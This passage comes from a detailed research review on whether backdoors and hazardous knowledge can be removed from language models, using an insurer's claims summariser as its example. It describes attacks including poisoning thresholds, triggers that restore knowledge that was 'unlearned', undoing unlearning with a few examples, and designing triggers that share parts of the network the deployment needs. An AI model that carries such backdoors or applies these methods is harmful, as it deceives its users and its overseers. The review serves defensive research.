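recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For instance, if the original model reached 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the recovery rate would be 90%.

Most of the tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, at settings that reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. Retraining still brought back most of the "forgotten" years even when they strengthened one method, RMU, until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%.

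They also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so they knew the birthdays were still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Removal worked better when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the birthdays into a model in the normal way and then unlearned them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy, so there was little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are shallow and easy to reverse, though they tested only one such set of facts.

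This exception may matter for backdoors. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a public model adds it after pretraining, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays, whereas the model learned the skills that the payload uses, such as programming, during pretraining. The link between trigger and payload might therefore be easier to erase than those skills. That would favour removing the backdoor over training skills away, but the birthday result is weak evidence about backdoors. A backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining text might also behave more like the pretrained facts.

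The test doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to divide programming into parts so independent that retraining on some would not teach the others. Their results are a reason to doubt that unlearning would erase the summariser's ability to program, but Deeb and Roger did not measure this.

### How little it takes to bring knowledge back

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning does anything that ordinary safety training does not. It compares two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a form of safety training that here taught the model to prefer refusals to correct answers. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, and NPO trains the model to avoid answers on that subject. The tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 1,273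 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The unprotected model answered 64.4% of them correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

The table gives the accuracy of the protected models on the biology questions, before and after several attempts to undo the protection.

| Attempt to undo the protection | Access needed | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
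| Fine-tuning on 10 examples without the removed knowledge | Permission to retrain | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling a direction in each block's activity | Control of the running model | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Putting a specially chosen text before the question | Input only, once someone has found the text | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten examples contained none of the hazardous knowledge, so they can't have taught the model the answers. They must have undone whatever was keeping it from using what it knew. RMU, the best removal method of its time, lost nearly all its effect and did worse than safety training against all three attempts. NPO did slightly better than safety training each time, but much of the knowledge still came back.

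The fall in accuracy from 64.4% to about 30% could easily have persuaded a deployer that the knowledge was gone. But these results are from 2024 and cover two methods and one fairly small model, and other ways of removing knowledge have lasted longer. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject. The sceptics' case is strong against removing knowledge after training, but weaker against filtering it out of the training data.

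Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that even successful erasure may not last, because a model can rebuild a capability from harmless knowledge it retains. For example, a model that has lost one route for making a chemical might work out another from general chemistry. How much this matters depends on the payload. A summariser that had really lost the ability to program would be unlikely to reinvent it while summarising a claim file, but a more capable model that reasons at length before answering might reconstruct a short command.

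Barez and colleagues also expect unlearning to work better for removing specific, identifiable data than for controlling a broad capability. On that view, unlearning should work comparatively well on poisoned documents.

### Unlearning the poisoned documents

If a developer could find the poisoned documents, strict unlearning would produce a model equivalent to one trained without them, which would have no backdoor. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practical methods come close to this. It used image classifiers and language models with three kinds of poisoning: one meant to make a model worse in general, one aimed at particular inputs, and one that adds random noise to training examples. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects across these attacks and models, even with a fairly large amount of computation.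 Pawelczyk and colleagues saw some signs of promise but concluded that the methods offered little benefit over retraining.

*MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark of image classifiers, included backdoors with triggers, and the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. Unlearning may therefore fail less generally than the title of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper suggests. However, image classifiers are a poor guide to chat models, and *MUBox* assumes that the model's owner has already identified the poisoned data.

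A real developer would probably find only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poison teaches the new model the trigger again. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple gibberish payload. Schoepf and Foster's method tries to remove the trigger from the trained model when only some of the poison has been found. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method.

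The insurer can't use any of this, because it has never seen the training data. It could only ask the model's developer to find the documents and deal with them, which wouldn't help if the developer is the attacker who uploaded the model.

### A removal step with a backdoor of its own

An insurer that doubts it can make a model unlearn programming might download one from which someone else has already removed it. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) showed that this is also risky, because whoever performs the unlearning can make the model appear to have lost knowledge that it recovers when a trigger appears.

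The demonstration used Zephyr-7B and questions about dangerous biology. The original model answered 67.1% of them correctly. Honest unlearning with RMU reduced this to 30.5%, and the compromised version scored 31.6%, so a tester who had only these questions would have passed it. With the trigger in the prompt, the compromised version's accuracy rose to 58.1%. The attack was much weaker when the unlearning method was NPO, where the trigger raised accuracy only from 29.1% to 38.7%.

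This attack combines both failures, since the knowledge is hidden rather than erased and a trigger reveals it. The attack also exploits capability dropping itself, because the deployer may trust the model more when it seems to lack a dangerous ability.

The attacker has to control the unlearning, so an insurer that does the work itself, with texts it has chosen and checked, is not exposed to this attack. Shang and colleagues tested text triggers in fixed positions, and the triggers' success depended heavily on the position. In the claims summariser, the insurer's software sets where the claimant's letter goes in the prompt, which might defeat a trigger planted for another position. Shang and colleagues also found a change to the running model that nearly stopped one compromised model from reproducing removed passages of books word for word. But on questions about the books' content, the trigger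 still raised that model's score well above that of an honestly unlearned model.

One recommendation is that anyone who publishes an unlearned model should report whether they tested whether triggers restore the removed capability. But an honest publisher could test only the triggers it thought of, and a dishonest one could leave out the trigger that works.

### Which attackers can exploit these failures

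The experiments by Deeb and Roger, and most of those by Łucki and colleagues, rely on retraining the model or cancelling a direction in its activations, which a claimant attacking the insurer's claims summariser can't do. They show that unlearned knowledge is often still in the weights, but they don't show whether a claimant could get at it.

Anyone who can download a model's weights, or fine-tune it through its provider, can attempt the retraining directly, and training on ten examples costs almost nothing. But a person who retrains a model to recover its dangerous knowledge is misusing it openly and does not need a backdoor.

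The insurer could also revive an unlearned skill by accident when it fine-tunes the summariser on a new year's claims. The same update might weaken a backdoor that uses the skill, as harmless fine-tuning did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. But the two effects may not cancel out, so the insurer would have to repeat the unlearning after each update.

An attacker who can only send text has other options. Łucki and colleagues needed access to the model's weights to find their specially chosen texts, but the texts then worked as input alone. A claimant who knew which public model the insurer had started from could apply the same unlearning to a copy, search for a text that worked on it, and hope that the text also worked on the insurer's version. Łucki and colleagues did not test this. They also found that models unlocked by such a text often gave incorrect and overconfident answers in conversation,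 so the attacker might get a bad script.

Supplying the missing information is much simpler. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use material in the prompt on a subject they had never learned. Even perfect erasure would therefore not stop an attacker who puts a complete script in a claim letter and uses the trigger only to make the model copy it.

Cleaning the weights also does not remove instructions stored elsewhere. Matsuoka notes that a dormant rule can sit in an agent's saved memory, in a document collection it searches, or in a plug-in, and can reach a model with no backdoor long after release. If the summariser looks up earlier claims, an instruction planted in one of them could come back with every search, and even a newly repaired model would read it.

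Matsuoka therefore puts most trust in controls outside the model, such as an independent check on every consequential action and backups that the agent cannot alter. These would work even if every attempt to remove a backdoor from the weights failed. They would not catch a false repair estimate in a claim summary, however. An insurer that fully accepted the sceptics' argument would also need someone to compare each summary with the claim file, and would save much less time by using the model.

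## Whether a backdoor can be separated from the functions it uses

Capability dropping and backdoor removal rely on opposite assumptions about how a model stores a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor makes a model switch from English into French. Backdoor removal assumes the trigger works through parts of the network that ordinary requests never use, so a defender can cut those parts out and the model can still write French. Capability dropping assumes the trigger works through the parts the model normally uses to write French, so cutting them stops the switch but also leaves the model unable to write French.

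Sharing of this kind is a problem for backdoor removal, but capability dropping depends on it. A defender who removes a model's ability to write French damages the parts it uses to write French for ordinary users. This stops a French payload only if the payload uses the same parts. A backdoor with its own small store of French sentences could survive.

### Neurons that clean inputs leave idle

The idea that backdoors occupy unused parts of a network goes back to research on image and speech recognition. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, triggered respectively by a pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a Post-it note. They reasoned that a backdoored network must have spare capacity, because it learns the attacker's task without getting noticeably worse at its own. In the face and speech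 networks, they found neurons that were active on triggered inputs but idle on clean ones.

This suggests a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. At first nothing changes, because these neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the backdoor weakens while clean accuracy holds. Finally clean accuracy falls too, and the defender stops. When Liu and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by about 4%, the attack success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

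The backdoors collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer. A defender without the trigger can't tell when this happens, and can only use the drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

A more serious weakness is that the attacker can prevent this separation through how they train the model. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that trains the clean and backdoored behaviour into the same neurons, so deleting idle neurons does little to remove the backdoor. To counter this, they fine-tuned the pruned network on clean data, a combination they called fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack success rate to zero while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

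The defence has done less well on language. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues) applied it to BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Five backdoors that had worked on 90% or more of triggered inputs still worked on 25% to 39% of them. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

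Jin and colleagues' own method corrects suspicious attention heads instead of deleting them. They noticed that a trigger makes many heads attend to the same words, so they retrained the suspicious heads to attend more like the others. Attacks still succeeded 11% to 22% of the time on the same task. Correcting a head makes more sense than deleting it if the model also uses that head on ordinary inputs.

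### A few modules or a few heads

Researchers have since looked for the parts of language models that backdoors depend on. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) studied backdoors that make a model produce toxic text. They used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and three-layer toy models (338,000 parameters).

The toy models learned from lists of words in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The trigger was a positive word followed by negative words. To see which parts mattered, Lamparth and Reuel replaced each part's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. They then measured the share of the model's ten most likely next words that were negative. In one toy model this share was normally 35%. It fell to zero when they replaced any of the three feed-forward parts,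 but rose to 44% when they replaced the attention in the second layer. Replacing the attention in the first layer made the output incoherent, so the result reveals little about the backdoor.

They concluded that the feed-forward parts in early layers matter most, together with the table that first turns tokens into numbers. But a backdoor can need a part that ordinary text needs too. Lamparth and Reuel therefore tried to reduce a whole module to the few operations that the backdoor requires. They found the directions in which the module's output varies most, a₁ to a_r, and replaced the module with

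f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂ + … + σ_r(a_r·h)a_r

where h is the list of numbers entering the module. The researchers choose the factors σ. Setting one to zero removes its direction from the output, and making it negative reverses the push. With such replacements they could remove, insert and modify backdoors, which is stronger evidence than the effect of disabling a module.

The backdoor's location also depended on which modules training could change. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the feed-forward modules while planting the backdoor, the toy models still learned a weaker one elsewhere, which took 50% more training and produced 60% less negativity. A developer who has to fine-tune on untrusted data might therefore freeze or constrain some modules.

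In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced backdoors in larger models to attention heads. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one that mislabels news articles, one that refuses every request, and one that complies with harmful requests. They calculated each head's average output on triggered inputs, then put this average into the model while it processed a clean input and measured how much closer the model came to producing the payload. Heads with a large effect were candidates for ablation.

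Ablating about 3% of the attention heads, or roughly 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, reduced the attack success rate by over 90%. Yu and colleagues also combined the outputs of the important heads into a single vector, v, that controls the backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the intervention as adding λv to the model's internal activity, where a positive λ strengthens the backdoor and a negative one suppresses it. Intervening at a single point in the model lowered the attack success rate on triggered inputs to as low as 0.39%, or raised it on clean inputs to close to 100%.

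*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found that a backdoor can depend heavily on individual attention heads. It made one head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens, so the head still passed information on but could no longer select which tokens it came from. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this reduced attack success by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

Lamparth and Reuel emphasise feed-forward parts, while Yu and colleagues emphasise attention heads. This disagreement may partly come from their methods, since a procedure that scores only heads can't find an important feed-forward part. Yu and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 1,000 examples, which may concentrate a backdoor more than pretraining would.

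Neither result establishes whether the model also uses the backdoor's components for ordinary work. Thirty heads are few enough to switch off, but if the model also uses them to summarise claims, the insurer can't switch them off without making the summaries worse. To find out, researchers have to identify the heads that serve the same function when there is no trigger and compare them with the heads the backdoor uses.

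### Heads that the trigger borrows

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it continue in German.

Lasnier and colleagues cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and translated both parts of each. To find the heads that the trigger uses, they added either the real trigger or a fake one of the same length to the English beginning. They ran the model on the version with the fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first token of the French continuation became. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they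 compared French and English beginnings in the same way, without triggers.

They then took the ten most important heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With s shared heads, this is

J = s / (20 − s)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten trigger heads were also among the top language heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.33 for French (five heads) and 0.43 for German (six heads). Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

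The poisoning does not seem to have created the language heads. Many of them also encoded Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers. The head that the two lists shared most strongly usually produced similar output whether the French came from a trigger or from an ordinary French beginning. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through existing language components instead of separate ones.

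Switching off the shared heads gave less consistent results. For German, the model became worse at predicting the continuation with and without the trigger, as one would expect if the backdoor and ordinary German use the same heads. For French, the two larger models were hardly affected in either case. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

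Ablating a handful of heads may not be enough to drop a capability. In the Gaperon models, it would damage German, a minor skill, but leave French nearly intact. Programming in a typical chat model is probably more like Gaperon's French than its German, so an insurer that wanted to drop programming would have to remove it much more thoroughly.

Some payloads may also share less machinery than others. Bouger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one of its eight triggers at a time. Training it to ignore the German trigger, or a trigger that changes letter case, also suppressed the French backdoor, so these behaviours probably share machinery. But the backdoors that print a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active unless the training targeted one of them. Bouger and colleagues plausibly suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change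 of behaviour.

### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

How an attacker writes the poisoned examples also affects how much a backdoor shares with the model's ordinary functions. Suppose a model is being trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and changes their labels to positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to positive reviews and leaves their labels unchanged, so the model learns the trigger as one more sign of a positive review.

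Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that defences tend to work against either dirty-label or clean-label backdoors, but not both. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CROW, which trains a model's layers to change their activity less abruptly, left an average attack success rate of 15.6% for dirty-label backdoors but about 90% for clean-label ones. BEEAR showed the same pattern. RepGuard left 91.7% for dirty-label backdoors and 30.6% for clean-label ones, while DeCE left about 60% for both.

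To explain this, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature often corresponds to something more specific than a neuron does. They compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger, and measured how strongly the model preferred the attacker's label to the right one. The total shift in preference splits into three parts:

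total shift = effect of the trigger alone + effect of the poisoned weights alone + interaction

For one dirty-label backdoor with a phrase as its trigger, the figures were 18.7 = 0.5 + 0.0 + 18.2. Almost all of the shift needed both the trigger and the poisoned weights, as the definition of a backdoor would suggest. Zeng and colleagues also sorted the 60 features most responsible for the shift in each attack into four types. The table gives one example of each type, with its average activity, and the type's share of the features, averaged over three triggers in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

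| Feature type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 51% | 21% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 23% | 18% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 18% | 41% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8% | 19% |

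Like the idle neurons in *Fine-Pruning*, an interaction feature in a poisoned model does almost nothing until the trigger appears. A mixed feature does ordinary work and becomes more active with the trigger. Dirty-label backdoors rely mostly on interaction features and clean-label backdoors mostly on mixed ones, so some backdoors are largely separate from the model's ordinary functions and others share features with them. CROW may fail on clean-label attacks because a mixed feature's activation only roughly doubles, which is a less abrupt change than an interaction feature's rise from nearly zero to 14.

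Deleting the mixed feature in the table would remove its ordinary activity of about 28 along with the excess. Zeng and colleagues instead clamp features, returning their activity to a reference value while the model runs. In most of their tests, no more than 10.8% of dirty-label attacks and 15.4% of clean-label attacks still succeeded, and the models lost little performance on ordinary tasks. So a defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without removing the functions it shares with ordinary tasks. However, Zeng and colleagues identified the features by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one on triggered inputs, and the insurer has neither a clean copy nor the trigger.

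### A separate trigger with a shared payload

A single backdoor can also be separate from the model's ordinary functions at one stage and share them at another. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed Gaperon's French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and found three stages, roughly recognition, selection and execution.

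In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the pieces of the trigger at the position of its last token. Many heads contribute, none more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that doesn't resemble French. Probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly classified it as English, although the model was about to write French. In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into French words, contributing about 62% of the total effect. It handles ordinary French the same way.

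Distinguishing how a model recognises a trigger from how it produces the output makes the findings about localisation and sharing easier to reconcile. In the study by Lasnier and colleagues, the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth, while the heads it shared with ordinary language were mostly in the later layers. Recognising three odd Latin words can be separate from ordinary French even though writing French is shared. Lamparth and Reuel's toy models are consistent with this. After the first layer, the trigger word was represented separately from the other positive words, but the negative words that followed were ones the model already used.

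A defender would therefore want to cut the signal after the model has recognised the trigger but before the signal reaches the parts of the model used for ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the activations at the trigger's last token, at any layer, stopped the trigger from working. But this method is imprecise, because that position also carries information about the rest of the text, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense afterwards. They did not measure the damage to ordinary French at scale. The evidence that the signal is geometrically separate from French is also weaker than the probe results suggest, because the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in many of the middle layers.

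In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective method using sparse autoencoders. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation, and switched those features off. Doing this in layer 15 of the same model reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero.

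The effect of switching off features depended heavily on where they were in the model. The results above came from features of the residual stream, the running total to which every attention and feed-forward part adds its output. Features of the separate parts could detect the trigger perfectly, yet switching them off hardly affected the payload. In the last layer, even switching off the residual-stream features didn't help, and the share of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. By that layer, the model had largely converted the trigger's signal into ordinary French output. A feature that an auditor can use to detect a trigger may therefore be useless for removing the backdoor.

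These figures are among the best from a search over many settings, and the strongest results came from autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger. Antoun and colleagues chose features that stay inactive on ordinary translation requests, so switching them off should not harm the model's normal French. But the drops from 82% and 92% were measured on triggered prompts, so they don't show that normal French is unharmed.

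The evidence that a backdoor's trigger is separate from the model's ordinary functions, while its payload shares them, thus comes largely from one family of models and one harmless payload. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing functions too. An attacker could also try to make trigger recognition less separate from those functions by training it into neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, as Liu and colleagues did, or by using clean-label examples.

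### When the deployment needs the shared function

Suppose two insurers download the same model, which has a backdoor that switches its summaries into French. One works only in English and can do without the model's French, but the other is in Montreal and needs it. The right defence for each depends on how the model stores the backdoor.

| How the model stores the backdoor | English-only insurer | Montreal insurer |
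|---|---|---|
| Trigger and payload are both separate from ordinary French | Remove the backdoor, because dropping French may leave the payload working | Remove the backdoor, at little cost |
| Trigger is separate, payload is shared | Drop French, or cut the trigger's signal | Cut the signal before it reaches ordinary French |
| Trigger and payload are both shared | Drop French | Turn the shared features down, or check the output, because any deletion damages French |

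The English-only insurer benefits most if the backdoor uses the same functions as the model's ordinary French. It can drop French without locating the trigger, then test the result with ordinary requests for French. If the model can no longer write French for anyone, a payload that uses the same functions should fail too. The test would be misleading if the backdoor had its own stored phrases, which is more likely when the payload is a fixed sentence than when it is a whole language.

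Dropping the model's programming skill should disable a backdoor that writes new malicious code for each request, but not necessarily one that repeats a memorised command.

For the Montreal insurer, it matters most whether the trigger is separate from the functions the backdoor uses. This is also true of a payload that misreports claims. Dropping functions can't help there, but cutting the connection between the trigger and the summarising might. Critical-neuron pruning and clamping suggest that the cut need not be complete, since both weaken shared parts of the model without deleting them.

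If the trigger is an odd phrase in a claim letter, similar to Gaperon's Latin words, the model may well recognise it in a part of the network that ordinary claims don't use. A trigger such as a common make of car would be harder to isolate, because the model has to recognise the car to summarise the claim. The attacker could therefore make even the recognition of the trigger depend on parts of the network that the insurer needs.

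## Whether a backdoor can be removed when its trigger is unknown

A defender can drop a function without knowing the trigger, but must know it to use NEEDLE or overwrite fine-tuning. This advantage would matter much less if the defender could also remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

CROW works without the trigger, though unevenly, and SANDE needs only a rough idea of the payload. Since late 2025, researchers have also tried training additional backdoors into the suspect model. The defender chooses the triggers for these backdoors and can therefore remove them. Researchers hope that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor, or that the planted ones can be used to find which parts of the model carry it.

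### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues published the most systematic test of whether removal spreads from one backdoor to another. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors in four classes:

- switching the text into French or German
- making it strongly positive or strongly negative
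- printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each backdoor had its own three-word trigger. The Gaperon models already had their French and German backdoors, so they received only the other six.

The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, starting from the same backdoored model each time. They trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web pages, about 1% of which contained the chosen trigger followed by the page's original text. Each step used 1,024 sequences, so this amounted to only about 200 triggered examples. They trained a control model the same way but without triggers, then measured the ASR of all eight backdoors.

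The backdoors still worked after the control training, so training on clean text alone did not remove them. However, removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing the German or letter-case backdoor also stopped the French one. In most such pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other.

The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained after removals aimed at other classes. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other backdoors, though removing "Bob" had almost no effect on the French one.

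The Gaperon results come closest to a defender's real situation. Removing either of the two language backdoors from pretraining also removed the other. The researchers later planted a lower-case backdoor, and removing it reduced the attack success rate of both language backdoors. This second result is more useful because a defender who downloads a suspect model would also be adding a backdoor to a model that already contains the attacker's.

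All the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of that form too and mostly kept working. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair that already had fairly weak transfer, so we can't tell from this test how much the form of the trigger matters.

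Transfer was stronger when more of the removal examples contained the trigger and when the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) was higher. A defender can adjust both, but the extra training may make the model less capable. Planting the eight backdoors reduced Qwen3-1.7B's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, from 60.3% to 54.0%, and removal then changed it by at most 0.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.9 points during planting. Bouger and colleagues attribute the losses to the additional training on web pages rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who plants backdoors also has to do some additional training.

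### Measuring how similar two removals are

Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to explain why some removals transfer and others don't. It compares how much two removals change each attention head and feed-forward part of a model.

Suppose the question is whether some other removal will also suppress the French backdoor. The researchers run texts that end in the French trigger through the model before and after a removal. For each component k, they calculate

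d_k = average of δ(h_k before, h_k after)

where h_k is the component's activity at the last token and δ measures how much two lists of numbers differ, usually as 1 minus their cosine similarity. This gives one number per component. They do the same for the removal that targets the French backdoor directly, and call its numbers r_k the reference. The distance is

CASD = |d₁ − r₁| + |d₂ − r₂| + |d₃ − r₃| + …

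Take an invented model with three components, in which removing the French backdoor directly produces the reference shifts (1.0, 0.1, 0.3). Two other removals produce these shifts on the same texts:

- Removal A: (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), at a distance of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2
- Removal B: (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), at a distance of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7

Removal A is more likely than Removal B to suppress the French backdoor, because it changes nearly the same components as the direct removal, by nearly the same amounts. Removal B mostly changes the second component, which the direct removal hardly changes.

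Real models followed this pattern. Early in each removal, the distance was large and the other backdoors still worked. In the runs where removal transferred to the other backdoors, their ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the successful runs ended at a distance below 300. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR, which is 1 when the two always rise together, was between 0.88 and 0.96 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

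These correlations are weaker evidence for the explanation than they look. The measurements come from texts containing the French trigger, so any training that stops the model from reacting to that trigger will probably change its activity in much the same way as the direct removal does. A small distance may therefore be partly a result of suppression rather than a cause of it. The measure also records only the size of each change, so two removals could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

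The insurer also cannot use CASD to check its own model, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger, both to write the test texts and to obtain the reference. CASD may help researchers find out which planted backdoors transfer most widely. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that it could also help an attacker design a backdoor whose removal differs from that of the usual backdoors.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

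Two other groups have turned the idea into a complete defence. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows what the attacker's backdoor is meant to do, but not its trigger. For example, the defender may suspect that some trigger makes the model answer harmful requests.

They reasoned that triggers with the same purpose should have similar effects inside the model, even if they look different. To test this, they measured the average change each trigger causes in a model's internal activity and compared the directions of these changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when one trigger was an odd word and the other a Shakespearean style.

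Repairing a downloaded model takes two rounds of fine-tuning. In the first, the defender plants the dummy backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. In the second, the defender uses another 200 examples to train the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic". The two rounds together took less than nine minutes per model on a single graphics processor, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

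The attackers' triggers were a long random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Before the repair, they produced harmful answers to 55–93% of 99 test requests, depending on the model and the trigger, compared with 0–7% afterwards. In separate tests where the model learned the dummy alongside three unknown backdoors, removing the dummy reduced the attack success rate of each to about 4% or less.

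Much of this effect seems to come from the dummy rather than the extra refusal training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left ASRs of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% for the dummy method. But there was no test of teaching the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting it first. That alone might have helped against the random-string backdoor, which evidently responded to odd words in general. In that model, "BadMagic" produced harmful answers to 33% of requests even before it was planted, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. It is less likely to have helped against the Shakespearean trigger, because "BadMagic" had worked on only 9% of requests in that model.

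After the repair, Llama scored slightly higher than before on a 0-to-10 helpfulness scale for all three attacks, but Mistral scored about half a point lower. The models also refused nearly every harmful request that had no trigger. Iwahana and colleagues did not separately measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

In the test of most interest for the claims summariser, the attacker's trigger and the dummy's both made models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy with the attacker's trigger present rose from 2% to 70.5% after the dummy was removed, close to the 72% it reached without a trigger. Mistral's accuracy with the trigger also recovered, to 46%, but its accuracy without one fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

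A wrong answer to a problem resembles a false repair estimate, because in both cases the payload uses an ability that the deployment needs. Dropping functions could not have stopped the wrong answer without removing the model's arithmetic. However, the models in this test appear to have learned both backdoors in the same round of training, whereas the insurer would have to add its dummy backdoor to a finished model.

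### Overwriting the attacker's payload

*Backdoor Collapse*, from October 2025, presents a method called Locphylax, which is meant to remove a backdoor even when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

Locphylax plants two backdoors. In one example, the triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both make the model answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training objective makes the model's last-layer activity more similar for the two triggers. In a second round of training, the model learns to give the correct answer when either trigger is present.

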